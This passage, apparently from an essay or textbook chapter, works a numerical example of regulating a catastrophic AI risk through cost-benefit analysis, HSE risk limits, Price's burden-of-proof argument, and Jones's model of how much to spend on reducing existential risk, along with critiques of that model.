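Without the rule, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year. In almost every year nobody dies, but about once in a thousand years a million people do. The rule cuts expected deaths by 900 a year, to 100. At $12 million per death, averting them is worth $10.8 billion, less than the $15 billion cost, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test. It would still fail at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, which gives a benefit of $12.8 billion.

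The regulator could instead ask households what they would pay for the rule and adopt it if the average answer is above the break-even point of about $115 a year. An average of $20 would total $2.6 billion, so she would reject the rule, while an average of $200 would total $26 billion, so she would adopt it.

Wording alone could produce a gap that large. If one questionnaire asks for a yearly amount and another for a monthly one, a household that writes "$20" on both has offered $20 a year on the first and $240 a year on the second. The study of birds in oil ponds suggests that people who have never thought about the question may well write the same number on either form.

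### Promoting values

A value-promoting regulator starts with the risk to each person. The event would kill 1 resident in 330 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so each resident's yearly risk of death is 1 in 330,000. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is 33 times higher, at 1 in 10,000, so it gives her no reason to require the rule.

She can use HSE's limit for accidents with many deaths. HSE considers a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable. The AI system's risk is five times this limit without the rule and half the limit with it. HSE meant the limit for a single industrial site, so applying it to a technology that endangers a whole country is questionable.

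It is also odd to have the same limit for 50 deaths and a million. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for assessing major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, assumed that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. Nobody designed this for a million deaths, but extending it that far gives a yearly limit of:

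$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Even with the rule, the system's risk would be 10,000 times this limit, so the regulator would have to ban it or demand far better safeguards. A cost-benefit analyst would not go nearly that far, because preventing the remaining 100 expected deaths a year is worth only $1.2 billion. HSE didn't go that far either, because its policy under the same guidance was not to enforce reductions in a risk that was worrying only because of the number of people it could kill.

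If preventing a death is valued at the American figure, British law would probably still require the $15 billion rule, but for a different reason. A yearly risk of 1 in 330,000 falls in HSE's tolerable range, so the test of gross disproportion applies. The rule costs 1.4 times its benefit. As a rule of thumb, HSE inspectors have allowed costs of up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. But British officials value preventing a death at about a fifth of the American figure, which raises the cost to about seven times the benefit. Whether British law would require the rule then depends on whether the risk counts as low or high.

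### A cheaper rule

Suppose the rule costs $8 billion a year instead of $15 billion. Its benefit is still $10.8 billion, so it now passes the cost-benefit test. Each resident's risk is still 1 in 330,000, so the individual limit still doesn't require the rule. A regulator who follows preferences would adopt it, but one who promotes values only by enforcing the individual limit would not.

This is because the individual limit does not depend on how many people share a risk, while a cost-benefit analyst adds up all 330 million small risks. An event that kills a million people would break the individual limit only if its yearly chance were more than about 1 in 30. A regulator who wants to protect life therefore also needs either a limit on total harm or, as in Britain, a duty to keep reducing tolerable risks.

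### Changing the probability

The assumed probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table shows what happens if it is, assuming the rule always removes nine tenths of the risk.

| Yearly chance without the rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of deaths averted | $108 billion | $10.8 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Cost-benefit test at $15 billion | Passes | Fails | Fails |
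| Cost-benefit test at $8 billion | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Each person's yearly risk without the rule | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Individual limit (1 in 10,000) | Met without the rule | Met without the rule | Met without the rule |
| Limit for 50 or more deaths (1 in 5,000) | Exceeded even with the rule | Met only with the rule | Met without the rule |
| Limit extended to a million deaths (1 in 100 million) | Exceeded even with the rule | Exceeded even with the rule | Exceeded even with the rule |

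Whatever the probability, the individual limit doesn't require the rule and the extended limit rejects the system. A survey's result still depends on its wording if people's answers don't change with the probability. The cost-benefit result and the result under the limit for 50 or more deaths both depend on the probability.

The cost-benefit test is least reliable near the break-even point. If the rule costs $15 billion, it passes when the yearly chance is above about 1 in 720. If it costs $8 billion, it passes when the chance is above about 1 in 1,350. Nobody can tell a 1 in 720 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance for an AI system. But if the chance is 1 in 100, the benefit is seven times the $15 billion cost, so the analyst could be badly wrong about several assumptions and still reach the right decision.

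Uncertainty about the probability can also strengthen the case for the rule. Suppose the regulator gives a 95% chance to the 1 in 1,000 estimate and a 5% chance to the 1 in 100 estimate. The rule then averts 1,305 deaths a year on average, a benefit worth $15.7 billion, and passes even at the higher cost.

According to Behrens and Özcan, France's limit on the chance of reactor core damage is ten times stricter than the American one.

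### When a risk is unlikely enough to ignore

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI and asked people to discuss AI's present harms instead. Price says that the editors couldn't have been certain enough to dismiss a catastrophe, though he doesn't claim one is likely, and that governments can deal with both kinds of harm.

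Price's argument relies on a point by the philosopher Heather Douglas about how serious different mistakes are. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. With an AI catastrophe, the worse mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it, and they must allow for the possibility that they are wrong.

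Suppose an official is 99% sure that the AI system can't cause the event, but thinks that if she is wrong, the yearly chance is 1 in 10. Her overall estimate is 1 in 1,000, the same as in the worked example. She isn't entitled to ignore 1,000 expected deaths a year because she is 99% sure. People responsible for a technology can also be much too confident. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

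Price is right about the burden of proof, but his principle doesn't favour either approach to regulation. Cost-benefit analysis already follows it. If the event killed 100 million people instead of 1 million, the $15 billion rule would break even at 1 in 72,000 instead of 1 in 720. HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths follows it only if the limit gets stricter as the death toll rises.

The principle also doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as "a very crude upper bound" for AI that threatens the whole species. It isn't clear what would count as a flight for an AI system. If it means a year of operation, and the permitted probability rises in proportion as the death toll falls, then 1 in 10 million for 8 billion deaths becomes 1 in 1,250 for a million. The system would slightly exceed that limit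 without the rule and easily meet it with the rule. The same scaling from HSE's limit gave 1 in 100 million, so the result depends heavily on the starting limit.

A critic could object that anyone can make a far-fetched story worth attention by imagining enough deaths. Price says we should listen to experts, and he points out that many leading AI scientists take existential risk seriously, though he admits that major figures are on both sides. His principle is a good reason to investigate a danger that many competent people fear, but the government can't use it to work out how much to spend on that danger.

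### Jones's estimate of what to spend

The economist Charles Jones tries to answer that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His baseline is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. That averages about 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as in the worked example, but with 330 times as many deaths in the country.

In his model, a typical person divides income $y$ between consumption and spending $x$ on reducing the risk. The person chooses $x$ to maximise:

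$$u(y-x) + \big(1-\delta(x)\big)\,\beta V$$

Here $u$ is the benefit of consuming now, $\delta(x)$ is the chance of extinction, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and $\beta$ discounts the future at about 1% a year. More spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

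He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
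| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of runs and zero in 33%. For comparison, he says Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

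A check suggests these percentages are too high. Jones's introduction says a person would pay $100,000 to avoid the whole 1% risk. Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP per person a year. But the model's recommended spending is 15.8% a year, to remove only a third of the risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 over the decade for a reduction worth about $33,000.

The March 2025 version of the model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If it included all ten years in the cost, optimal spending in the baseline would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeded about 2.4%. The simulations use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

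Jones's broader claim that society should spend much more could still be right. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not specifically for the next ten years. He also makes the pessimistic baseline assumption that spending a year of American GDP (about $29 trillion) would remove only a quarter of the risk, whereas in the worked example $15 billion a year removes nine tenths. If even a few precautions work that well, they are worth buying even if the risk is much lower. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

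### Replies to Jones

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, but doubts that people are willing to pay as much as Jones assumes. She looks at US spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones's model would suggest.

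Chevalier suggests that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find it hard to judge very small risks. The second seems more likely, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. But a low price doesn't prove a low willingness to pay. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm may value her life at far more than the purchase implies. Chevalier's comparison shows what governments have paid for, which, like Starr's accident records, is a poor guide to what citizens want.

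In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions whether governments can pay for safety separately from deciding how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He also notes that total American investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, so under Jones's baseline the United States would have spent about 16 times as much on safety as it invested in AI.

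Spending on that scale also makes it harder to deal with other dangers. Martin and Pindyck imagine two catastrophes that would each halve future consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either one, but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both. If averting each costs 35%, either project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but society does best by averting only one, because after paying for the first, people have less left and need it more. This effect hardly matters for a $15 billion rule, which costs about 0.05% of GDP, but it would matter a great deal for a programme costing 15.8%.

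### What the example leaves out

The worked example ignores the benefits people would lose if the rule slowed AI down. If the rule delayed a medicine by a year and 5,000 people died as a result, the rule would have to avert deaths for more than five years to make up for them.

In slides on his earlier work, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. On one common assumption about how people value extra income, they would accept a 33% risk. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. This reasoning can justify someone accepting the risk for herself in return for the benefit, but it doesn't justify a government imposing a 25% risk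 on people who would refuse it.

The example also assumes that one country's rule controls the whole risk. If half the risk came from foreign developers whom the rule didn't cover, it would avert only 450 expected deaths a year, worth $5.4 billion, and would fail the cost-benefit test even if it cost $8 billion. The yearly chance of the event would still be about 1 in 1,800, above HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths. Chevalier warns that other countries may let Americans pay for safety research, or take more risks if the United States restrains its own developers. On the other hand, the example doesn't count deaths abroad. If the event would also kill 2 million people elsewhere, and the regulator valued their lives equally, the rule's full benefit would triple.

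The most serious omission is that nobody agrees on the probabilities. Lashkari suggests deciding without agreement by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible probability. That method supports the $15 billion rule if the plausible range runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but not if the highest plausible probability is 1 in 1,000. A developer would then have a strong incentive to argue that 1 in 100 is implausible, and the regulator would have to decide how much evidence to demand before accepting this.
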